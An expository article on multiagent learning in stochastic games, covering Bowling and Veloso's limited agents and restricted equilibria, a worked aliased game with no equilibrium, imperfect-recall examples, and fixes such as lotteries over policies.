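# What learning should aim at when limited agents in a stochastic game have no equilibrium

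## Learning in stochastic games, and what a limited agent is

Multiagent learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn in the same environment and what each one earns depends on what the others do. Examples include robot soccer players and routers that share a network. Since the 1990s, much of the field has borrowed its goal from game theory and aimed for an equilibrium, a situation in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. This goal makes sense only if an equilibrium exists. Theorems from the 1950s and 1960s mostly settle whether one exists for agents that can play anything the rules allow, but not for agents with ordinary limitations. There are several rival answers to what these limited agents should learn instead.

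### The game and its equilibria

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the model on which most of this work rests. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, a retrospective on that paper, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, has

- n agents and a set of states;
- for each agent i, a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents together choose the joint action a;
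- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a).

In each round of a stochastic game, the agents choose actions simultaneously, collect rewards and move to the next state. A stochastic game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, and one with a single state is a matrix game, such as rock-paper-scissors, played repeatedly.

Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, suggested the example of firms that compete for a market period after period. A small version has two cafés on one street. The state is which café the regulars favour. Each morning, both owners choose between the full price and a cut price. The day's profits and the chance that the regulars switch both depend on the two prices and on which café is the favourite. Cutting the price costs money today but may win customers for tomorrow, a trade-off that a one-state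 game lacks.

A memoryless policy is a rule that gives action probabilities from the current observation alone (the literature usually says "stationary policy"). One café owner's policy might be to charge the full price with probability 0.9 when the café is the favourite and 0.4 otherwise. Randomness matters because a player who always plays Rock will lose every round to an opponent who has noticed. The agent randomizes afresh at every step, unlike in a lottery over policies, where it draws one policy before play starts and follows it throughout. Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso, in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2004), worked with memoryless policies, partly because they are compact. With ten states and two actions, 20 numbers specify a memoryless policy, while a lottery over all the deterministic policies needs 1,024. They also found it hard to make sense of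 a learner that commits at the outset to one deterministic policy.

Agents want long-term reward, which has two common definitions. The discounted value from a starting state s₀ is the expected sum

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a steady profit of 1 a day is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The average value is the long-run mean reward per step. For the average, Bowling and Veloso assume that the game is ergodic, meaning that play can get from any state to any other whatever the policies, so the starting state makes no difference.

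Under discounting, the initial state does matter, and more so for a limited agent. Against fixed opponents, an unlimited agent has a policy that is best from every state. An owner who must post the same price whoever the regulars favour may have no such policy, because a price that works well for an owner they favour can work poorly for one they don't. Bowling and Veloso therefore fix one initial state and have each agent maximize its value from that state only.

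A best response to the others' policies is a policy that gives an agent at least as much value as any other policy it could play against them. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response to the rest. In the only Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability one third.

Shapley proved that every discounted two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, has an equilibrium in memoryless policies. Fink and Masayuki Takahashi independently extended the result in the same year to any number of agents with any rewards. For average rewards in general-sum games, Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has approximate equilibria. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, reports that as of the end of 2026 nobody knows whether they always exist with three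 or more players. This question is settled for ergodic games, which have memoryless equilibria for any number of players. So researchers who wanted their algorithms to find an equilibrium could usually assume that one existed.

### Two families of learners

Bowling and Veloso sort the learning algorithms of their time by what the algorithm looks for.

Equilibrium learners compute an equilibrium directly. Michael Littman's Minimax-Q (1994), built for two-player zero-sum games, keeps a table of estimated long-term values, with one entry for each state and each pair of actions. After every step the algorithm takes the entries for the new state, treats them as a matrix game and solves for the payoff that the agent can guarantee itself there. It then moves the entry for the previous state and actions a little towards

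reward + γ × (guaranteed payoff in the new state).

Littman and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 1996 that this procedure reaches the equilibrium if both players keep trying every action, however the opponent otherwise plays. In 1998, Junling Hu and Michael Wellman published Nash-Q, which extends the procedure to general-sum games by solving for a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game at each new state.

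Without an equilibrium, these algorithms generally have no defined target. Bowling and Veloso allow a partial exception for Minimax-Q, because a policy that maximizes an agent's worst case can still exist when no equilibrium does. But two such policies need not be best responses to each other.

Best-response learners look for the policy that does best against whatever the others are doing. The simplest is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in 1989 for a single agent. Its table has entries only for the agent's own actions, and each update moves an entry towards

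reward + γ × (highest entry for the new state).

The agent treats the other agents as part of its environment, which is legitimate as long as their strategies stay fixed. Neyman notes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that a player whose opponents all follow fixed memoryless strategies faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Once the opponents learn too, the environment changes as the agent learns it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this among the points where the correspondence between games and single-agent learning fails.

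Bowling and Veloso's WoLF-PHC (2002) is a less naive algorithm of this kind. In policy hill-climbing (PHC), the agent shifts probability in small steps towards the action with the highest estimate, rather than jumping to it, so it can settle on a mixed policy. WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast") keeps the steps small while the agent does better than its own average past policy would, and makes them larger while it does worse.

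Neither Q-learning nor WoLF-PHC refers to an equilibrium, but both depend on one because a group of such learners could settle only at an equilibrium.

### Rational learners and convergent learners

*Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, Bowling's 2003 doctoral thesis, defines two properties of a learner. A learner is rational if, whenever the other agents' policies converge to memoryless policies, its own policy converges to a best response to them. A learner is convergent if its policy always converges to some memoryless policy. The second property usually requires a condition on the other learners, and the thesis mostly examines self-play, where all agents run the same algorithm.

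Now suppose that all the learners in a game have both properties.

1. Each learner is convergent, so the policies approach some limit π* = (π₁*, …, πₙ*).
2. Take any agent i. The others' policies have converged, and agent i is rational, so πᵢ* is a best response to the rest of π*.
3. This holds for every i, which is exactly the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

The same argument implies that if a game has no equilibrium, rational learners cannot all settle on fixed policies, however well they are designed. At least one must keep changing its policy forever or stop playing best responses.

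Each of the older algorithms had only one of the two properties. Q-learning is rational, but it learns deterministic policies, and none of the nine deterministic pairs in rock-paper-scissors is an equilibrium, so two Q-learners have no equilibrium to converge to. Minimax-Q converges but is not rational. Against an opponent who plays Rock 80% of the time and Paper and Scissors 10% each, always playing Paper earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a round on average, but Minimax-Q still plays each action a third of the time and averages 0.

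Matching pennies shows how WoLF gets both. Each of two players shows heads or tails; the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Write x for twice the first player's probability of heads, minus one, and y for the same quantity for the second player. The first player's expected payoff is then xy and the second's is −xy, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players climb the slope of their own payoff in very small steps, x changes at a rate proportional to ℓ₁y and y at a rate proportional to −ℓ₂x, where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are their learning rates. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², therefore changes in proportion to

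xy(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

With equal learning rates this is zero, and the players circle the equilibrium forever. Under the WoLF rule, the first player learns more slowly than the second when ahead (xy positive) and faster when behind (xy negative). The product is negative in both cases, so the circle becomes an inward spiral. Bowling proved convergence for every two-player, two-action repeated game. The proof uses a version of the rule in which each player judges whether it is winning by comparison with an equilibrium strategy, so the proof also assumes that an equilibrium exists. For games with several states, the thesis had experiments but no proof.

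Garrido-Merchán's monograph collects later impossibility results that limit this programme. They show that uncoupled learners, which adjust without knowing one another's rewards, do not in general converge to Nash equilibrium. These results apply even when equilibria exist. Limited agents may have a more basic problem, because there may be no equilibrium to converge to.

### What limits an agent

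Bowling and Veloso define a limitation broadly, as "anything that can restrict the agent from learning or playing optimal policies". Some limitations are physical. A broken actuator can prevent a robot from making some movement, and badly tuned servos or slipping wheels can make it do something other than what it chose. Engineers hardwire many mobile robots to stop when an obstacle comes too close, which is sensible but occasionally not the best action. Sensors may also fail to distinguish between different states. An agent that cannot tell two states apart must use the same action probabilities in both, which is called state aliasing. The café owner who cannot find out whom the regulars favour is an aliased agent. Memory can sometimes help, since yesterday's takings may reveal whom they favour, but a memoryless policy does not use that information.

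Designers impose other limitations deliberately, because learning would otherwise take too long. (Bowling and Veloso call these "rational limitations", a term unrelated to rational learners.) Designers lump states together, or reuse a ready-made solution to a subproblem across a region of the state space. They give the agent a parameterized policy, today usually a neural network, with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. They add artificial rewards, such as one for moving the ball upfield, even though the best play is sometimes a backward pass. Exploration is also a limitation in this sense, because an agent that must sometimes try a random action cannot play its best policy exactly.

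These limitations are common and can hardly be avoided, because an agent that learned separately about every state of a large problem would never finish.

### Two models of a limited agent

The first of Bowling and Veloso's two models treats the limited agent as an unlimited agent in a different game. This implicit game has the same agents and states as the original, but its actions, transitions or rewards may differ. Each new action corresponds to a fixed set of probabilities over the old ones, so anything an agent can do in the implicit game it could also do in the original. If an actuator is broken, its action in the implicit game has the same effects as doing nothing. If an agent picks at random between its two actions 10% of the time, choosing "full price" in the implicit game means charging the full price with probability 0.95 and the cut price with probability 0.05. The implicit game's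 reward function includes any artificial rewards.

Take rock-paper-scissors with one player who must play Paper exactly half the time and can divide the other half freely between Rock and Scissors. In the implicit game this player has two actions: A, an even mix of Rock and Paper, and B, an even mix of Paper and Scissors. The unlimited opponent's expected payoffs are:

| Opponent's action | Against A | Against B |
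|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1/2 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1/2 |

The limited player does best to choose A two thirds of the time, which means playing Rock with probability 1/3, Paper 1/2 and Scissors 1/6 in the original game. The opponent responds by playing Paper a third of the time and Scissors otherwise, and wins an average of 1/6 per round, compared with 0 in the unlimited game. When Bowling and Veloso ran WoLF-PHC for both players, they settled on this pair of policies, even though the unlimited learner did not know about the other's limitation. This was a small test in a game with one state, which avoids most of the difficulties of stochastic games.

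An implicit game is itself a stochastic game, so under discounting it has an equilibrium by Fink's theorem, and this is also an equilibrium for the limited agents. With artificial rewards, however, the agents' equilibrium strategies are best responses under the altered rewards and may do badly under the real ones.

Aliasing does not fit the model, because in any stochastic game, implicit or not, an agent can set its action probabilities in one state without changing those in another. The owner who cannot see the state has to raise the price in both states or in neither, and no change to the actions or rewards of individual states reproduces that constraint.

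The second model handles it by removing policies and leaving the game unchanged. A restricted policy space is the set of policies a limited agent can play. For the aliased owner, it contains every policy with the same price probabilities in both states. Bowling and Veloso require only that the set be non-empty and compact, which here means that it includes its limit points. Without compactness, a best response could fail to exist for a technical reason. For example, an agent allowed to play Rock with any probability below 1, but never exactly 1, has no best policy against an opponent who always plays Scissors.

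They compare the two models by which limitations each captures in a straightforward way:

| Limitation | Implicit game | Restricted policy space |
|---|---|---|
| Broken actuators | yes | yes |
| Hardwired behaviour | yes | yes |
| Poor control | yes | yes |
| State aliasing | no | yes |
| Artificial rewards | yes | no |
| Exploration | yes | yes |
| State abstraction | no | yes |
| Reused subproblem solutions | no | yes |
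| Parameterized policies | no | yes |

Most techniques that let learning scale to large problems have a "no" in the middle column, so Fink's theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists when agents use them.

For limited agents, the corresponding concept is a restricted equilibrium, in which each agent plays the best policy in its own restricted policy space against the others. The argument about rational and convergent learners still applies, with "best response" now meaning the best that the agent can actually play, so if limited learners of this kind all settle, they settle on a restricted equilibrium. But a restricted equilibrium may not exist. Rock-paper-scissors has none when the players can use only deterministic policies. Bowling and Veloso also give a three-state zero-sum game that has none, in which the players may randomize as they like but cannot tell the states apart.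 They proved that restricted equilibria do exist in several special classes of games and limitations. For the remaining cases, they list an open problem at the end of the article: "What is the goal of learning when equilibria do not exist?"

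## A small game in which limited players have no equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in deterministic policies because, whatever the two players choose, at least one of them could win by switching. If one player loses with Rock against Paper, that player would do better to switch to Scissors. The opponent would then do better to switch to Rock, and the switching would continue forever.

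This game seems to lack an equilibrium because the set of policies has gaps: it includes Rock and Paper but no blend of them. A set of policies is convex if it contains every blend, in fixed proportions, of any two policies in it. Convex restricted policy spaces guarantee an equilibrium in a game with one state, but Bowling and Veloso showed that they do not in a game with several. Their counterexample, which Martin Zinkevich found, is small enough to work through by hand.

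### The aliased game

The players are Row, who chooses U or D, and Column, who chooses L or R. The game has three states.

- In s₀ nobody earns anything. Column's choice decides where play goes next: L leads to sL and R leads to sR. Row's choice has no effect.
- In sL, Row pays Column 1 if the actions are U and L, and nothing otherwise.
- In sR, Row pays Column 1 if the actions are D and R, and nothing otherwise.
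- From sL and sR, play always returns to s₀.

Neither player can tell the three states apart, so each must use the same action probabilities in all of them. Row plays U with probability p, and Column plays L with probability q. Each player's policy is therefore a single number, which can take any value from 0 to 1, so the average of two policies is also a policy the player can use. For example, an equal blend of playing L 20% of the time and playing L 60% of the time is playing L 40% of the time, which Column can also do.

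On a trip from s₀ and back, Column can earn the 1 in two ways. Column can choose L in s₀, with probability q, and L again in sL, again with probability q, while Row chooses U, with probability p. Or Column can choose R twice while Row chooses D. The expected payment per trip is therefore

g = pq² + (1 − p)(1 − q)².

So Column earns a reward only when it picks the same side twice in a row and Row's action matches that side. A trip takes two steps, so Column's average reward per step is g/2. The discounted value from s₀ is γg/(1 − γ²), or about 4.7g when γ = 0.9. Under both definitions of long-term reward, Column wants to maximize g and Row wants to minimize it.

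The original also includes a small probability ε that play moves from s₀ to the wrong one of the other two states. This makes every state reachable whatever the players do, which the average-reward version requires. It changes the payment per trip to (1 − ε)g + εq(1 − q). The best replies do not change as long as ε is below 1/2, so the calculations below leave ε out.

### Why no pair of policies is stable

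For a fixed value of Row's p, the coefficient of q² in g is p + (1 − p) = 1, so the graph of g against q is a parabola that opens upwards. Its highest point on the interval from 0 to 1 is therefore at one of the ends. Always playing L (q = 1) earns Column p, and always playing R (q = 0) earns 1 − p, so Column should always play L if p is above 1/2 and always play R if p is below it. At p = 1/2 the two are equally good, but mixing them is worse. If Column mixes evenly, its two choices disagree half the time, and it earns 1/4 instead of 1/2.

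For Row, the same expression rearranges to

g = (1 − q)² + p(2q − 1),

which is a straight line in p. Row should choose p = 0 when q is above 1/2 and p = 1 when q is below 1/2. At q = 1/2 every p does equally well.

An equilibrium would have to satisfy both players at once. Column's best reply is always q = 1 or q = 0. If q = 1, Row must play p = 0, and Column should then switch to q = 0. If q = 0, Row must play p = 1, and Column should then switch to q = 1. That exhausts the possibilities. The values of g at a few points show the same thing:

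| | p = 0 (always D) | p = 1/2 | p = 1 (always U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (always L) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| q = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| q = 0 (always R) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Column can move up or down the table looking for larger numbers, and Row can move left or right looking for smaller ones. In every cell, at least one of them can do better by moving.

### What each player can secure

Row can hold Column to at most 1/2 per trip by playing p = 1/2. With any other p, Column could earn more than 1/2 by always choosing the side Row favours. Column can guarantee itself 1/4 by playing q = 1/2, because g is then 1/4 whatever Row does. With any other q, Row could reduce the payment to the smaller of q² and (1 − q)², which is below 1/4.

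Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when what one player can guarantee equals what the other can hold that player to. They note that this is true for any family of policies. In the aliased game these two numbers differ, at 1/4 and 1/2, which gives a second proof that it has no equilibrium.

The gap also shows that the game doesn't just narrowly miss having one. At any pair (p, q), the amount Column could gain by switching to a best reply, plus the amount Row could gain, comes to

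max(p, 1 − p) − min(q², (1 − q)²),

which is never less than 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The sum is smallest at p = q = 1/2, where the whole gain of 1/4 would be Column's. If the aim is instead to make the larger of the two gains as small as possible, the best choice is p = 1/2 with q ≈ 0.707 (or its mirror image, q ≈ 0.293), where each player could still gain about 0.207 per trip.

It matters which player is aliased:

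| Who is aliased | Column's equilibrium payoff per trip |
|---|---|
| Neither player | 0 |
| Column only | 0 |
| Row only | 1/2 |
| Both players | no equilibrium; between 1/4 and 1/2 |

If Row can see the state, it plays D in sL and U in sR and never loses anything. If only Row is aliased, Column can pick a side at random in s₀ and then stick to it, so Row has to guess the side. The game becomes matching pennies with a prize of 1, and both players randomize evenly. Column can therefore win something only when Row is aliased, and the equilibrium disappears when Column is aliased too.

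### A slip of sign in the published example

The description above differs from the published one only in who receives the 1s. Bowling and Veloso label them as payoffs to the row player, but the example would then fail because the game would have an equilibrium. Column would want to minimize g, an upward-opening parabola with its minimum in the interior, at q = 1 − p. Column's best reply to p = 1/2 would be q = 1/2, Row would have no reason to change p, and the pair would be an equilibrium worth 1/4 to Row.

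In their proof, Column plays L when p, Row's probability of U, is below 1/2 and R when it is above. These are Column's best deterministic replies under the printed sign, but a mixed reply does better. At p = 1/2, for example, an even mixture cuts Column's loss from 1/2 to 1/4. The same labels and replies appear in Bowling's thesis and in an earlier technical report by Bowling and Veloso (2002), where play stays in sL or sR forever instead of returning.

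The error can be fixed by assigning the payoffs of 1 to Column and swapping L and R in the proof's list of replies. The theorem still holds, so convex restricted policy spaces do not guarantee a restricted equilibrium.

### Why the usual proof fails

Existence proofs for equilibria usually rely on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. An equilibrium is a pair of policies that belongs to its own set of best replies. The theorem guarantees that one exists if the policy spaces are convex and compact, the sets of best replies are nonempty and convex, and limits of best replies are best replies to the limiting policies. The aliased game meets every condition except convexity of the best-reply sets, because Column's best replies to p = 1/2 are q = 0 and q = 1 but no value in between.

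The game has an equilibrium if only Row is aliased. Column then chooses a side once, playing L with probability q, and earns pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This payoff is linear in q, and when p = 1/2 Column is indifferent among all values of q. On a graph of best replies, Column's curve runs along the bottom, rises vertically at p = 1/2 and continues along the top. Row's curve has to cross the vertical stretch, and does so at q = 1/2. When Column is aliased too, its best reply jumps from one end to the other, so the vertical stretch is missing and the curves never cross.

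The square in Column's payoff comes from using one probability twice. In *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) explain more generally that when players forget things during a game, each player's expected payoff is a polynomial in the action probabilities and may contain products or powers of that player's own probabilities. They also note that even two-player zero-sum games of this kind can lack equilibria.

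Squares do no harm if they bend the payoff the other way. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's absentminded driver (1997) is on a motorway with two exits that look the same. Leaving at the first pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. If the driver continues with probability x at each exit, the expected payoff is

x² + 4x(1 − x) = 4x − 3x².

This curve has a single peak at x = 2/3, where the driver expects 4/3, compared with 1 for always driving on. Randomizing helps the driver because it sometimes produces different actions at the two exits, which is what the driver wants. Column needs to take the same action twice, so randomizing gets in the way. The sign of the payoffs therefore matters, because under the printed labels Column would want to take two different actions and randomizing would help.

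### Forgetful players in other games

Game theorists met the same difficulty in games of imperfect recall, in which a player may forget something they once knew. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate it with a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, then chooses again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The shooter scores only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper does not jump to that side. In their workshop version, a goal is worth 3 to the shooter and every other outcome is worth −1.

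Let x and y be the shooter's probabilities of left at the two decisions, and z the goalkeeper's probability of jumping left. The chance of a goal is

xy(1 − z) + (1 − x)(1 − y)z.

If either player favoured a side, the other could exploit it, so in an equilibrium both would have to choose each side with equal probability. But when all three probabilities are 1/2, the shooter scores only a quarter of the time and has an expected payoff of 4 × 1/4 − 1 = 0. By picking one side and sticking to it, the shooter would score half the time and raise the expected payoff to 1, but the goalkeeper would then jump to that side. The shooter can guarantee an expected payoff of 0, and the goalkeeper can hold the shooter to 1. These payoffs correspond to scoring probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, the same two numbers as in the aliased game.

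If Column could recognise s₀ but still could not tell sL from sR, it would have one probability for the first choice and another for the second, and each trip would be exactly a penalty shoot-out. Reducing Column's aliasing in this way would therefore not restore the equilibrium. In the original aliased game, Column is a shooter who also cannot tell which of the two decisions it is making, so x = y = q. Tewolde and colleagues also study this kind of shoot-out.

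This game is a variation on one in Wichardt (2008), *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*. In Wichardt's game, as described by Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016) in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, the first player chooses a or b, forgets which, and then chooses c or d. The second player acts without having seen either choice. The first player would like to play (a, c) half the time and (b, d) the other half. But randomizing independently at the two decisions, with even odds, produces each of the four combinations a quarter of the time. A lottery over policies would produce the mix the player wants, but it amounts to a form of memory.

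Wichardt's player forgets only one of his or her own actions. Čermák and colleagues prove that with such mild forgetting, and if no player faces the same decision twice without noticing, a two-player game has an equilibrium exactly when the same game with memory restored has one in which the players ignore what they remember. The shoot-out does not meet this condition, because a shooter with memory would go left after choosing left and right after choosing right, which a forgetful shooter cannot do.

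A car chase in Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, is an even closer relative of the aliased game. The absentminded driver is now fleeing from a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or further along the motorway. A camera at the second exit catches anyone who leaves there. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q, the driver escapes with probability

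p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The driver's best reply is always deterministic: continue past both exits or leave at the first. The chase then reduces to matching pennies without randomizing, which has no equilibrium. The policeman can hold the driver's chance of escape to 1/2 by waiting in each place half the time. The driver can guarantee a chance of at most about 0.38, by continuing with probability 0.62. This game lacks the left-right symmetry of the aliased game, so the absence of an equilibrium does not depend on that symmetry.

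Lambert and colleagues credit Wichardt with the non-existence result, and note that Tamer Başar and Geert Jan Olsder had observed the phenomenon informally in 1999. Zinkevich's example, in print by 2002, also predates Wichardt's. It added the link to learning, because its players are memoryless agents of the kind that reinforcement learning produces.

### Rational or convergent, but not both

*Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) introduced rationality and convergence as requirements for a good learner. In the aliased game, no learning rule can have both in self-play.

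Rational learners can settle only on a restricted equilibrium, and this game has none, so more data, better exploration or more careful step sizes cannot help. WoLF's variable learning rate turns circling into an inward spiral when there is an equilibrium at the centre. Here the natural centre is p = q = 1/2, but against p = 1/2 Column earns

g = 1/4 + (q − 1/2)²,

so q = 1/2 is the worst policy that Column could choose.

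The conflict arises only when both players are learning. If Row's policy stays at p = 0.6, a Column learner can settle on always playing L and earn 0.6 per trip, the most an aliased Column can get. Two learners can also settle if they aim at something other than best replies.

Any goal for learning in this game therefore involves a compromise. If the players settle on fixed memoryless policies, at least one of them could gain at least 0.207 per trip by switching to another. A Column learner that settles on its safest policy, q = 1/2, always earns 1/4, even against a Row that always plays U, when it could earn 1. If the players instead take turns switching to a best reply, they cycle through the four corners of the table forever. Column earns 1 per trip after each of its own adjustments and 0 after each of Row's. The remaining option is to relax the players' limits, for instance by giving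 them memory or a lottery.

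## Keeping equilibrium as the goal

Equilibrium may still be a reasonable goal despite the aliased game. Rational learners can settle only at an equilibrium, where an agent that finds out what the others are playing has no reason to change its own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium also gives each player a payoff that the opponent cannot reduce. Some combinations of game and limitation always have an equilibrium. For the rest, a designer can let the agents draw a policy at random before play, or aim for the profile closest to being an equilibrium.

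### Games and limitations that keep their equilibria

Bowling and Veloso start from the lemma that a stochastic game has a restricted equilibrium if each agent has a convex restricted policy space and a convex set of best replies to whatever the others play. The proof applies Kakutani's theorem, whose remaining conditions hold because an agent's value changes continuously with the joint policy. The aliased game fails only the condition on best replies.

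They then prove existence for five classes:

| Class of game | Condition on the restricted policy spaces | Type of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | convex | discounted or average |
| All stochastic games | statewise convex | discounted |
| No-control games (actions never affect the next state) | convex | discounted or average |
| Single-controller games (one agent's actions determine the transitions) | statewise convex for the controller, convex for the others | discounted |
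| Team games (all agents receive the same rewards) | none beyond being non-empty and compact | discounted or average |

In a matrix game, an agent's payoff is linear in its own policy once the others' policies are fixed, so a blend of two best replies earns as much as either. The same is true in no-control games, because the agent's policy doesn't affect d(s), the share of time that play spends in state s. The average reward is the sum over states of d(s) times the expected reward there, which is again linear in the agent's policy. Bowling and Veloso's example is a space probe on a fixed trajectory, whose instruments decide separately when to collect data. The aliased game would join this class if a fair coin, instead of Column, decided whether play went from s₀ to sL or sR. Column would then earn pq/2 + (1 − p)(1 − q)/2 per trip, and p = q = 1/2 would be an equilibrium worth 1/4.

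A restricted policy space is statewise convex if the agent can mix action probabilities in each state independently of the other states. The proof for this class fixes the other agents' policies, so the remaining agent faces a Markov decision process.

1. Suppose that one policy is best from some states and another is best from the rest. The agent can combine them by following, in each state, whichever policy is worth more there. The combined policy is at least as good as both from every state, so some policy is best from all states at once.
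2. Let x and y be two policies that are best from every state. They must have the same value V(s) in each state s.
3. Let z be a blend with weight α on x and 1 − α on y. The values of z are the only solution of the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Putting V into the right-hand side for z gives αV(s) + (1 − α)V(s) = V(s), so V is the solution.
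4. The blend z is therefore also best from every state. The best replies form a convex set, and the lemma applies.

The argument fails at step 1 in the aliased game. Against p = 1/2, always playing L and always playing R are equally good from s₀. But with γ = 0.9, always playing L is worth about 2.63 from sL, and always playing R is worth about 2.13. From sR the order is reversed. The combined policy would play L in sL and R in sR, which Column cannot do because it cannot tell the two states apart.

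Broken actuators, hardwired behaviour and forced exploration usually pass the test, because they limit what an agent does in a state without tying its choice there to its choices in other states. Robots that choose freely at hallway intersections and follow a fixed routine in between usually pass too.

The result for single-controller games combines the two arguments. The aliased game is a single-controller game because only Column affects which state comes next, so the theorem guarantees an equilibrium when Row is aliased and Column is not. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They do not cover the opposite case, which still has an equilibrium because a Row that sees the state never has to pay.

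Team games always have an equilibrium, and the proof doesn't require a fixed-point theorem. The agents' common value is a continuous function on a compact set, so some joint policy maximizes it, and no agent can improve on that maximum by changing its own policy. If Row received the same payment as Column instead of making it, Row could always play U and Column could always play L, and each would earn 1 per trip even though neither can tell the states apart. Routers that see only their own queues but are all rewarded for total traffic also form a team game.

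For agents with conflicting interests, these results do not cover most of the limitations that make learning practical, as Bowling and Veloso acknowledge. Aliasing forces an agent to use the same policy in all the states it confuses, and in a neural network a single weight can affect the policy in an enormous number of states. The policies that a network can represent often do not form a convex set, in which case even the results for matrix games and no-control games do not apply.

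A game with aliasing can still have an equilibrium. J. B. Rosen proved in 1965 that an equilibrium exists whenever the policy spaces are convex and compact and each player's payoff is continuous in all the policies and concave in the player's own. Concavity here means that a blend of two of the player's policies earns at least the corresponding average of their payoffs. With the signs printed in Bowling and Veloso's article, the aliased game meets these conditions, so that version has an equilibrium.

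Checking for concavity is harder in larger games. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard once a player's payoff is a polynomial of degree three or more in that player's own variables. The paper also gives a series of increasingly powerful polynomial-time tests, shows that almost every concave game passes at least one of them, and applies them to several games with forgetful players.

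### Forgotten actions and coarse grids

Čermák and colleagues' criterion says that when players forget only their own actions, a game has an equilibrium if and only if the same game with memory restored has one in which the players ignore the restored memories. This kind of forgetting is formally called A-loss recall. A player has it if, whenever the player cannot tell two histories apart, the player either saw and did the same things in both or took different actions in them at the same earlier decision point.

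The criterion holds because a player who follows a deterministic plan can work out their past actions from the plan itself. Restoring memory therefore adds no new deterministic plans, and in these games only deterministic deviations need checking. So a profile available to the forgetful players is stable in their game exactly when it is stable in the game with memory restored.

One of their examples shows how an equilibrium can still exist when a player lacks memory. A player with memory faces two decisions, each with three actions. At the first, equilibrium requires probability 1/2 on the third action and allows any split of the rest between the other two. At the second, the probabilities of the first two actions must be in the ratio 2 to 3. Without memory, the player can't tell the decisions apart and must use the same probabilities at both. Only (1/5, 3/10, 1/2) meets both requirements.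 If the requirements had conflicted, there would have been no equilibrium.

The criterion does not cover the aliased game, because Column meets the same decision twice on every trip, a condition that Tewolde and colleagues call absentmindedness. A designer can use the criterion to check whether an equilibrium exists, but not to create one where there is none. Čermák and colleagues prove that even this check is NP-hard.

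State abstraction has a more encouraging result when the underlying states vary smoothly. For example, a designer might divide a robot's continuous position into cells and have the robot act the same way throughout each cell. Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024), in *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces*, replace the continuous game with a finite one whose states are the cells, averaging the costs and transition probabilities over each cell. The finite game has an equilibrium by Fink's theorem. If the cells are small enough, the policies in that equilibrium form an ε-equilibrium of the original game, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, even to a policy that uses the exact position.

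The basic version of the theorem requires compact state and action spaces, bounded continuous costs, and transition probabilities that change continuously with the state and the actions. The result also extends to state spaces that are not compact. How fine the grid must be depends on ε and the starting state. The theorem does not help in the aliased game, because it relies on neighbouring states behaving almost alike, and opposite actions are rewarded in sL and sR. Any finer partition that separated them would remove the aliasing.

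### What the first learning experiments tested

Bowling and Veloso ran WoLF-PHC in self-play on rock-paper-scissors with one player forced to play Paper half the time, and the free player came to earn 1/6 per round instead of 0. They also ran it on Colonel Blotto, in which one player divides four regiments between two battlefields and the other divides three. Whoever sends more regiments to a battlefield wins one point plus one for each regiment defeated there, and the other player loses the same amount. With no limitations, the weaker side's equilibrium payoff is −14/9. When the stronger side could place only two of its regiments and the other two were placed at random, the learners again converged to the restricted equilibrium, and the weaker side's payoff rose to 0. They converged much faster than in the unlimited game, since one of them had fewer probabilities to adjust.

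Both tests used matrix games with convex restrictions, and such games always have an equilibrium. The tests therefore do not show what WoLF-PHC would do in a game without one.

Self-play research has since moved to much larger games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) measures learners by how much a worst-case opponent could win from them, and notes that in complex games a low but nonzero value tends to mean reliable wins in practice. Its formal model is equivalent to games in which players forget nothing, so it does not test the case where no equilibrium exists either.

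### Drawing a policy before play

Lotteries over policies restore an equilibrium in the aliased game. Before play starts, Column tosses a fair coin to choose between "always L" and "always R", and then keeps to the result. Row plays U with probability p = 1/2. Whatever Row does against this lottery, the expected payment per trip is

p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2,

so Row has no reason to change. Column cannot earn more than 1/2 against p = 1/2, so Column has no reason to change either. The lottery raises Column's security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself, from 1/4 to 1/2.

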